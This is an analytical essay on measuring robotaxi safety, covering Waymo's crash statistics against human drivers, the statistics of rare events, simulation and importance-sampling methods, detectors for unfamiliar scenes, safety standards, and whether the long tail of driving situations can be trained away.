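Waymo had 183 injury crashes of all types, and it avoided more than twice that number, 389, at junctions alone. Even if unanticipated situations had caused all 183 crashes, and came to cause five times as many, the fleet would still injure people less often than the benchmark.

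Rear-end crashes show the smallest improvement. In the institute's data, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, when human drivers would have done so about 22 times. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars from behind 13 times, compared with 22 expected, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of those 13 crashes may have happened because the Waymo car stopped unexpectedly in an unfamiliar situation, but the published totals don't separate them from crashes in which the driver behind wasn't looking.

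### Rare disasters

Crash counts measure how often harm occurs, but not how severe it is. A short record may include none of the few severe crashes that matter most.

For example, suppose the chance that a crash does more than $s$ times the harm of the mildest one is $s^{-1.2}$. Then only one crash in 250 is more than 100 times as bad as the mildest, but such crashes cause 40% of all the harm. A record of 183 crashes would have a 48% chance of including none of them.

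Ordinary crashes are unlikely to follow such a curve very far, because the number of people in the vehicles limits the harm. Events that involve many cars at once are more uncertain. Human drivers make mistakes separately, but thousands of Waymo's cars run the same software. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a possible source of new and serious crashes. A faulty update could have a similar effect, and cars that stop in an earthquake could block ambulances across a city.

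Like blackouts, such events happen at a rate per year, so the $3/n$ rule applies with $n$ in years. Six years of operation without a disaster rules out only disasters that happen more than once every two years on average, however many cars the fleet has.

### New roads and new software

The crash record also provides little evidence about kinds of driving it doesn't include. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the fleet has driven relatively little and where California has barred it from driving for now. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow.

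Software changes are a harder problem, because Waymo combines the miles driven by every version since 2020. At Waymo's present pace, a release used for six weeks would cover about 24 million miles. Human drivers would have about five serious-injury crashes in that distance. If the release had none, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate was at least 42% lower than theirs. Human drivers would have about half a fatal crash in the same distance, so a release with none would show almost nothing about its fatal crash rate. Combining versions is reasonable if each is at least as safe as the one before, but the August 2025 release that led cars to pass stopped school buses was worse in at least one respect.

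Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of an old record carries over to a new version or city. The assessor who needed 69 million miles without a death needs no further miles if certain that the new version is no worse than the old one. At 99% certainty, the assessor needs another 19 million. At 80%, the assessor needs another 170 million, more than in the original test, because the assessor had strong reasons to trust the original design and has only the weaker belief that the new one is no worse.

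### When deaths will become informative

Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024. Its figures by city add up to 171 million by the end of 2025, and the total passed 271 million six months later. The fleet now drives about four million miles a week. It grew by about 46% between NHTSA's estimate of January 2026 and Waymo's November recalls.

How soon a comparison of fatal crashes becomes useful depends on how much safer the cars are. The table uses the human rate of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles and shows when Waymo would have an 80% chance of demonstrating, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower:

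| Waymo's true rate | Miles needed | At four million miles a week | If weekly miles grow 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% below human drivers' | 290 million | July 2026 | July 2026 |
| 50% below | 880 million | mid-2029 | mid-2028 |
| 20% below | 6.5 billion | 2056 | late 2032 |

If Waymo prevents deaths about as well as it prevents injuries, its next few data releases could therefore settle the question for city streets. Waymo's published intervals are slightly stricter than this test, and to meet that standard it would need about 330 million miles if the number of fatal crashes stayed at two. The true human rate on Waymo's streets may also be lower than 2.2, because the institute's figure includes fast suburban roads where Waymo drove less. A lower rate would make every date later.

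### The cost of another nine

Engineers often express reliability in nines, so that 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software team until 2022, said in an October 2025 interview that each nine takes about the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years.

This is compatible with a heavy tail if exposure grows exponentially, even though each tenfold reduction in surprises multiplies the total miles needed by a fixed factor of ten or more. If a fleet's total miles double every year, they grow tenfold in 3.3 years, so each nine takes 3.3 years if the tail is light ($a$ near 0), 6.6 years if $a = 0.5$, and nearly 17 years if $a = 0.8$. The time per nine stays constant only while the total keeps doubling every year. Better designs could shorten it.

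Crash rates are a poor test of Karpathy's claim. Earlier studies found crash rates for Waymo or its predecessor that were 64% and 55% below that of human drivers, and the institute's latest figure is 68%, so a decade of work has not added anything close to another nine by that measure. The crash rate probably can't fall that far. The institute's researchers judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor to 54 of its 64 crashes, and avoiding the other ten would have put its rate only 73% below the human one. Stoppages or wrong decisions per mile would measure progress better if companies published them consistently.

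In 2022, Alyssa Vance used nines of reliability (99.9% is three nines) to explain why self-driving cars had taken so long. About one person dies for every 100 million miles Americans drive. Vance reasoned that if drivers make 100 decisions a mile, they make one fatal error in every ten billion decisions, while a very good machine-learning model of the time made an error in perhaps one of every 30,000.

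Vance was right that high average accuracy is far from enough for driving. But the comparison counts every mistake the model makes and only the fatal ones people make. Human drivers make errors constantly, and these usually do no harm because other people react and roads leave some room. Kalra and Paddock's figures give 174 reported crashes for every death, and many more crashes go unreported. Assuming 100 decisions per mile also adds two nines to the human record by itself.

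Comparing Waymo and human drivers on the same outcome avoids these problems. Human drivers would have had 19 times as many serious-injury crashes as Waymo over the same miles, which puts Waymo 1.3 nines ahead (interval 0.8 to 2.0). Waymo's lead on deaths is still unproven.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2020 researchers at IIHS studied more than 5,000 crashes and estimated that self-driving cars might prevent only about a third of them. An industry group replied that the cars could avoid 72%, according to Claims Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (2020). IIHS's result six years later was 68%, much closer to the industry group's figure.

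However, Automotive Fleet reported that the low estimate applied only to cars that see better than people and never fall asleep, but take the same risks people do. To avoid the other two-thirds of crashes, the cars would have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. Waymo programmed its cars to keep to the speed limit, so its record supports the institute's reasoning more than the headline suggests.

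Forecasts of deployment were far too optimistic. In March 2018 Waymo and Jaguar announced plans for up to 20,000 driverless cars in the first two years of production, but Waymo's whole fleet was less than a quarter of that size in November 2026. Elon Musk predicted in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in June 2025, in a small number of cars in Austin, each with an employee on board.

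Kalra and Paddock's figure of 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles has turned out to be fairly close, though they were not trying to predict how fast fleets would grow. Waymo took about ten years from the report's publication to come within 2% of that distance, and drove more than four-fifths of it in the last 18 months. Nearly all of those miles came after the cars had started carrying the public, as Kalra and Paddock expected.

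## Testing beyond the road and handling what was not anticipated

Companies stage dangerous situations on test tracks or generate them on computers to find them before the public is in the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes software that reviews the millions of miles its cars drive each week, along with tens of billions of simulated ones. A simulated mile can be as useful as thousands of real miles or of no use at all, depending on where its scenes come from.

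### Making danger more common

Most miles are uneventful, so testers can save time by making dangerous moments more common and then correcting the results to match, a method statisticians call importance sampling. Suppose a test car follows other cars, and the car ahead brakes abruptly in one of every 10,000 encounters. The test car crashes in a tenth of those cases and never otherwise, so its true crash rate is one per 100,000 encounters. Without importance sampling, measuring that rate with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, or ten million encounters.

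The testers could instead draw half the encounters from ordinary traffic and make the car ahead brake abruptly in the other half. In 2,000 tests, about 1,000 include abrupt braking and about 100 end in a crash. Abrupt braking is 5,000 times as common in these tests as on the road, so each crash counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimated crash rate per encounter is

$$\frac{100 \times \frac{1}{5{,}000}}{2{,}000} = 0.00001$$

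which is correct, and about as precise as the result from ten million ordinary encounters.

In practice, testers don't know in advance which moments are dangerous, and DNV describes a way to find them. The testers use a simple statistical model to estimate where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies, run the next tests close to it, and update the estimate after each result. They then draw some tests from the region that looks dangerous and the rest from ordinary conditions, in case the model is wrong. After correcting for this uneven sampling, they can state an upper limit on the failure rate at a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. The method gave tighter limits than random testing for a cruise control system and for a drone that had to stay within a range of heights. The limit holds only if the simulator resembles the real system and the testers have described ordinary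 conditions correctly.

Unanticipated situations can violate that last condition. Suppose that once in 100,000 encounters a mattress falls off the vehicle ahead, and the test car always crashes. This doubles the true crash rate. If the simulator has no mattresses, the estimate stays at 0.00001, with the same small margin of error. If it has mattresses at the right frequency, the 1,000 tests drawn from ordinary traffic have a 1% chance of including one. If they did include one, the estimate would jump a hundredfold, to 0.001. The average estimate over many such test programmes would be right, but 99% of the programmes would never encounter a mattress.

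### A real car in virtual traffic

Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes how Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan used this approach on a real self-driving car. The car drove on an urban test track in Ann Arbor and a highway track in Ypsilanti, while a computer surrounded it with virtual vehicles. The team took data from real traffic, removed the long stretches in which everyone behaved as expected, and used the rest to train the virtual drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres when these would test the car most. Because the team knew how rarely real drivers make such manoeuvres, it could convert the results into a crash rate for ordinary traffic.

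The university says the method can reduce test miles by 99.99%, or ten-thousandfold. The researchers' estimates range from about a thousandfold to a hundred-thousandfold, depending on the setting. A ten-thousandfold reduction would cut Kalra and Paddock's requirement from 275 million miles to 27,500, which one car driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour could cover in under seven weeks.

That would be a very large saving, but it applies only to crashes that the virtual traffic can cause. The virtual vehicles could cut in or brake, but they could not drop a ladder. If the computer sent their positions straight to the car's software, as seems likely, the experiment also did not test whether the car's cameras could detect them. The experiment therefore gives an efficient estimate of how the car copes with bad drivers, a familiar hazard that causes a large share of crashes.

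Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, explain why such methods are hard to extend. A neural network learns by averaging a correction over many examples. If only one example in a million contains useful information about danger, the other 999,999 contribute mostly noise. Under the paper's assumptions, the variance of the correction is then at least a million times what it would be if training ignored the ordinary examples. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous moments to learn from. Engineers also can't train the software on crashes alone, because it has to learn from the near misses it handled well, as Liu and Feng (2022) point out in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*.

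Importance sampling is also harder in crowded scenes, because each test result must be corrected for every road user whose behaviour the testers changed, and these corrections multiply. Suppose changing one road user's behaviour raises the average squared correction by half. With 20 road users it rises by a factor of $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, so 3,300 tests provide roughly as much information as one ordinary test would. Liu and Feng say this is why many methods handle only short scenes with a few moving objects. The Michigan team avoided much of the problem by changing behaviour only at critical moments.

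The 2024 paper also argues that it is "not essential" whether dangerous events have a long-tailed distribution, because their rarity is the real obstacle. That is reasonable for measuring a crash rate or training a network, but the distribution does matter for finding and fixing problems one at a time. On Koopman's two hypothetical roads, surprises are equally rare overall, yet a billion miles of testing eliminates almost all of them on one road and hardly any on the other.

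### Where the scenes come from

Most simulated testing starts from a catalogue of scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out. Engineers vary the speeds and distances, either over ranges they choose or in proportion to how often the values appear in recordings. The results give a failure rate for each type of scenario, and an overall rate if someone has measured how common each type is. Judging whether the catalogue is complete is a separate problem, and existing tests for it are weak.

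In adversarial search, software changes a scene little by little, keeping the changes that bring the car closer to failing, until the car fails. It can find within hours a weakness that a fleet might not meet for years. But the search does not follow any fixed distribution, so the number of failures it finds mostly reflects how long it ran, and some of them may need a combination of events that will never happen.

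Recorded drives contain real events, but the recorded traffic can't respond to the simulated car. If new software brakes where the old software did not, the recorded car behind will drive straight through the simulated one. Waymo therefore uses simulations in which other road users react, but those reactions have to be realistic. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives the example of a roundabout where one car is circulating and another is about to enter. If the simulated drivers leave different gaps from real ones, the simulation can underestimate how often the cars collide and make the self-driving system look safer than it is.

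In February 2026 Waymo introduced a more ambitious generator, the Waymo World Model. According to Waymo (2026), it builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that creates interactive scenes and was trained on an enormous variety of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and the output of the cars' lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Its engineers have used it to generate scenes with a tornado, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. A company spokeswoman told TTNews that traditional simulators are limited by the road data companies collect, while this one can show situations the fleet has never observed.

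The elephant in Waymo's demonstration is absent from most cars' training data, but an engineer did think of it. Engineers can control the generator through written requests, road layouts and the car's own movements, so its scenes depend on what they ask for as well as on what people chose to film. Neither the requests nor the footage shows how many elephants cars meet per million miles. A generator can therefore supply missing data and still leave out situations that the designers failed to anticipate.

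The Waymo World Model could do more if engineers did not choose every scene. It can turn ordinary dashcam videos into simulations, and a large collection of other people's videos would include events that nobody at Waymo had imagined. The collection would still be useless for estimating how often such events happen, because dashcam owners mostly share dramatic footage. The simulated physics may also be unrealistic. Genie was trained on flat video, so the way a floating sofa reflects laser light is partly a guess, and a car that fails in a generated flood may be reacting to a flaw in the simulation.

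| Method | Where its scenes come from | What failure rate it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed drives | What the fleet has met | A rate for recorded kinds, if the sample of drives is random |
| Scenario catalogue | A list of types, with chosen or measured speeds and distances | A rate for each type |
| Importance sampling | A model of ordinary traffic, altered to include more danger | An overall rate for whatever the model contains |
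| Adversarial search | Whatever brings the car closer to failing | None without a correction |
| World model | Training videos and engineers' requests | None, unless somebody knows how common each scene is on the road |

All of these methods usually test one car at a time, so they would probably have missed the overload in the San Francisco blackout.

### Noticing that a test has failed

Generating an unknown kind of situation is useful only if someone notices when the car gets it wrong. Software can easily detect a collision, but Waymo's recent recalls are mostly about subtler mistakes. If a car drives smoothly down an empty closed lane, without hitting or braking for anything, the failure will be missed unless the simulator has a record of the closure or the reviewer knows about it.

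Waymo uses an AI reviewer called the Critic to look for unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable driving in simulation and on the road. The company says that without a good reviewer, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". A separate reviewer helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the driving software. If both were trained on the same recordings, and those include no police rolling roadblocks, the driving software may overtake one and the Critic may fail to flag it.

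Suppose that the generator can realistically produce a share $q$ of all kinds of situation that cause failures, that the checks recognise a share $s$ of those failures, and that every repair works. If both shares are the same for common and rare kinds, unlimited simulation leaves a fraction

$$1 - qs$$

of the original failure rate. At 90% each, 19% remains. To get the same fivefold reduction by driving, a fleet would need about 28 times its total miles if $a = 0.5$, and about 4,000 times if $a = 0.8$. Simulation is therefore most valuable when the tail is heavy. But going from ten billion to a hundred billion simulated miles would not touch the remaining 19%, because those failures involve scenes the generator can't make or mistakes the checks can't see.

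Waymo seems to accept a version of this. It writes in its list of lessons that driving without a person on board reveals new situations that human drivers or simulations "might unconsciously smooth over".

### Detecting the unfamiliar

A car might be able to handle a new situation if it can detect that something is strange and respond cautiously. Koopman notes that people often do this. A driver who feels that something isn't right slows down, which gives them time to work out what to do. But machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in cases they were not trained for.

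Engineers can add a monitor that scores how much each scene differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A popular method, conformal calibration, is to score a large set of ordinary scenes and set the threshold so that only, say, 1% of them exceed it. About 1% of future ordinary scenes will then cause a false alarm, as long as they resemble the earlier ones. *Vehicle-Conditional Split-Conformal Calibration for Risk-Budgeted Sub-Second Proxy-Triggered Vehicle Instability Warnings* mentions recent uses of the technique for warning systems and detectors of unfamiliar input.

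This controls false alarms but not misses. Engineers would need a representative sample of unfamiliar scenes to measure the share that a monitor misses, and they don't have one. They can test the monitor on a set of odd objects, but the result applies only to those objects. Robotaxi operators do not appear to publish any miss rate, although it is the most important number about this safeguard.

A hypothetical monitor shows why the number could be bad even if the technology is good. Suppose an unusual scene occurs once every 430 miles, the rate implied by Waymo's case study, and the monitor judges the scene every 20 seconds while the vehicle travels at 25 miles per hour. It makes about 3,100 judgements for each unusual scene. Suppose also that its scores for ordinary scenes follow a bell curve, and its scores for unusual scenes follow the same curve shifted by three standard deviations, which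 is a clear separation. With a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor misses a quarter of the unusual scenes and raises a false alarm every 14 miles. If the operator raises the threshold to allow only one false alarm per 430 miles, the monitor misses two-thirds of the unusual scenes.

Some checks work without recognising that a scene is unfamiliar. Waymo's cars have a separate system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that would cause a collision. It can keep the car from hitting an object without identifying it. The system is presumably one reason the cars have so few serious crashes, but it offers little protection when the danger isn't a solid object in the way. According to the June recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the freeway incidents happened because cars failed to recognise construction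 zones or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. In the second case the car may have recognised the construction zone, so a warning that the scene was unfamiliar would not have helped.

### When stopping is the hazard

For most cars in difficulty, the minimal risk condition is a stop, but stopping can itself be dangerous. CarPro's *wacky waymo adventures robotaxis gone rogue* describes a video of a Waymo car in Texas that had stopped between the gates of a railway crossing while a train approached nearby. Waymo later restricted some routes.

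Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* discusses a harder case. A teenager in Arizona got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and then stayed where it was for more than eight minutes. In 2023, a Cruise car made the opposite mistake when it pulled over after a collision while a woman was trapped underneath. Staying put after contact with a person would have been right for Cruise but wrong in Arizona, so neither a fixed rule to stay put nor one to move clear would have worked in both cases. The right response depends on where the person is, and a fallback that has to interpret the scene is no longer a simple backup that engineers can verify separately.

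The harm from frequent stops also adds up. The imaginary monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would stop the car about 42 times for each unusual scene it caught. Even if stopping always prevented the harm such a scene would have caused, it would reduce total harm only if driving on through the scene was more than 42 times as dangerous as an average stop. That is quite plausible if the car parks on a quiet street, but it may not be if the car stops in a fast lane. A gentler response, such as slowing down and leaving more space, does less harm when the alarm is false, so the car can use it more often.

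### Driving in fewer places, or with fewer cars

An operator can avoid some unfamiliar situations by narrowing the operational design domain, as Waymo did when it left the freeways. In the earlier example, freeways made up 1% of a fleet's miles and produced a tenth as many new kinds of situation as city streets at $a = 0.5$. Giving up that 1% of miles would cut the number of new kinds by 9%. But the operator would stop learning about freeways unless it kept testing there with a person behind the wheel.

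Conditions can also change around a car that started its trip inside its domain. California now lets local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must not enter and must leave if already inside, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. This should keep the cars away from a long-running fire, but it depends on an official having time to draw the zone and on the cars being able to get out, and neither is likely in the first minutes of an earthquake.

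Another precaution is to release new software or open new areas in stages and watch for trouble. Paoletto reports that Waymo enters a city through trials on closed courses and then phased testing on public roads. Staging limits how many people a fault can affect, but a small stage will reveal only common faults. The software release of August 2025 was followed by about 1.5 school bus violations a week in Austin. If Waymo had first installed it on 5% of its Austin cars, those cars would have averaged one violation every 13 weeks, and a four-week trial would have had a 74% chance of finding none. A violation also helps only if somebody notices it, and the cameras that recorded the Austin violations belonged to the school district.

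The freeway service is a less encouraging example. Nusca (2026) writes in *What California regulators want from Waymo* that Waymo brought it back gradually after the suspension in May. The gradual return may well have kept the number of incidents down, but the company expanded the service before it had solved the problem, even though it was looking for this failure.

### What the standards accept as evidence

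ISO 21448 aims to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios. The manufacturer first sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of harmful events. It then works out how much testing would show that the system meets the criterion, and does it. The evidence may include long road tests, randomised simulations, tests with degraded sensor signals and experience from similar vehicles. After release, the manufacturer has to keep watching for hazards it missed.

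The standard sensibly does not require anyone to list the unknown scenarios. But if the evidence is miles driven without a harmful event, the $3/n$ rule applies, and showing that severe harm is rare takes hundreds of millions of miles. Simulation results cover only the scenarios the simulator can generate. A manufacturer can also make the task easier by choosing a lenient criterion or arguing that its test miles were unusually demanding, so the reliability of the safety argument depends heavily on who checks it.

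UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose development Koopman led, relies on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It sets no required number of test miles and no pass mark for crashes. Under the standard, the developer should acknowledge that the argument has gaps and choose indicators that would expose them once the cars are in use. For example, if the safety case includes the claim that the cars recognise closed freeway lanes, each time a car enters one, that is evidence against the claim, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The developer then has to find out why it happened and correct both the argument and the car.

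This approach is better for unanticipated situations because it uses harmless failures, which are far more common than crashes. Its weakness is that an indicator tracks a claim somebody thought to make. If nobody had considered that a person could be trapped under the car, nobody would have written an indicator for it, although a broader indicator, such as one for any movement after a collision, might have detected the problem. A good safety case can still be wrong, and both standards are voluntary in the United States.

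### Is the tail too heavy to train away?

Koopman thinks the number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes, because context and local custom change what ordinary things mean. Retraining on the known ones doesn't always work. Catching enough of them for cars to drive without human help is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. Until then, people have to handle the rare cases that the cars can't, and Koopman thinks the companies have conceded this by hiring remote assistants.

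Developers disagree about whether a single neural network is enough for self-driving. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting on single networks that turn sensor data into steering commands and, the companies say, can reason much as people do. Waymo has tried such systems and found that on their own they don't meet its safety standard. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car can't just try again when that happens. But Waymo also relies on broad training. Its cars use a model trained with Google's Gemini to interpret scenes far outside their normal training data, such as an officer's hand signals at a crash. The model is too slow to steer the car, so it supplies hints to a faster system.

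If such models work, counts from older cars overstate the problem. A car with general knowledge may handle most strange situations the first time it meets them, instead of having to learn thousands of kinds separately. People already rely on general knowledge when they learn to drive. Liu and Feng point out that learning typically takes them less than a hundred hours, but they also bring some sixteen years of experience with dogs, floods and police officers. Training on a vast range of text and video is meant to supply roughly the same background.

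Koopman's best evidence is that the same failures have returned after repairs, both on freeways and near school buses. The rate at which Waymo's cars stopped and seemed to need help in California also held steady over two recent quarters. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep running into situations they have no script for. However, the repeated failures involve familiar kinds of situation, and nearly all of the stops must too. The failures and stops therefore show that training is difficult, not that the tail is heavy. The existence of remote assistants is also weak evidence, because a car that met only a dozen kinds of situation, and was unsure about each, would need them just as much.

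Koopman's suspicion that bad behavior is hard to train out of single-network designs doesn't explain the school bus incidents very well. Waymo says its system is not a single network, and it traced the fault to a particular release and feature.

The developers' best evidence that their systems can handle unfamiliar conditions comes from new cities. Each has streets, customs and weather that are new to the fleet, so a system that had only memorised conditions in Phoenix should do badly elsewhere. Waymo now operates in 15 cities, and its injury crash rate in Austin is about as far below its human benchmark as the rate for the whole fleet is. The share of Motional's remote sessions that involved unusual obstacles fell after general improvements in how its cars avoid objects, which may also be evidence of this ability.

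Crash rates are only a rough measure of generalisation, though. Waymo maps and tests a city before opening it, its cars can request help, and a car that stops in front of something strange usually hurts nobody. The low crash rate shows that the combination of software, maps, caution and people works in new places, but not how often the software alone can handle something new.

To decide between the two views, an operator could measure the share of new kinds of situation that a car mishandles at the first encounter, without remote help, and how that share changes from one software version to the next. It would freeze a copy of the software on a certain date and, over the following months, collect kinds of situation that do not appear in its earlier records. It would draw these from a random sample of driving, so that the ones the car handled without incident count too. Reviewers from outside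 the company would decide which kinds are new and what a good response would be. The operator would then run the frozen version, and versions from earlier years, through simulations of the same scenes.

If broad training works, newer versions should mishandle a steadily smaller share of scenes that none of them has seen. If Koopman is right, that share should stay roughly level, however well each version handles the scenes it trained on. Distinguishing a 20% share from a 10% share takes about 200 new kinds of scene. Waymo's fleet would meet that many in five weeks even if a new kind turned up only once per 100,000 miles. Finding them would take longer than the driving, since reviewers would have to search a sample large enough to contain them.
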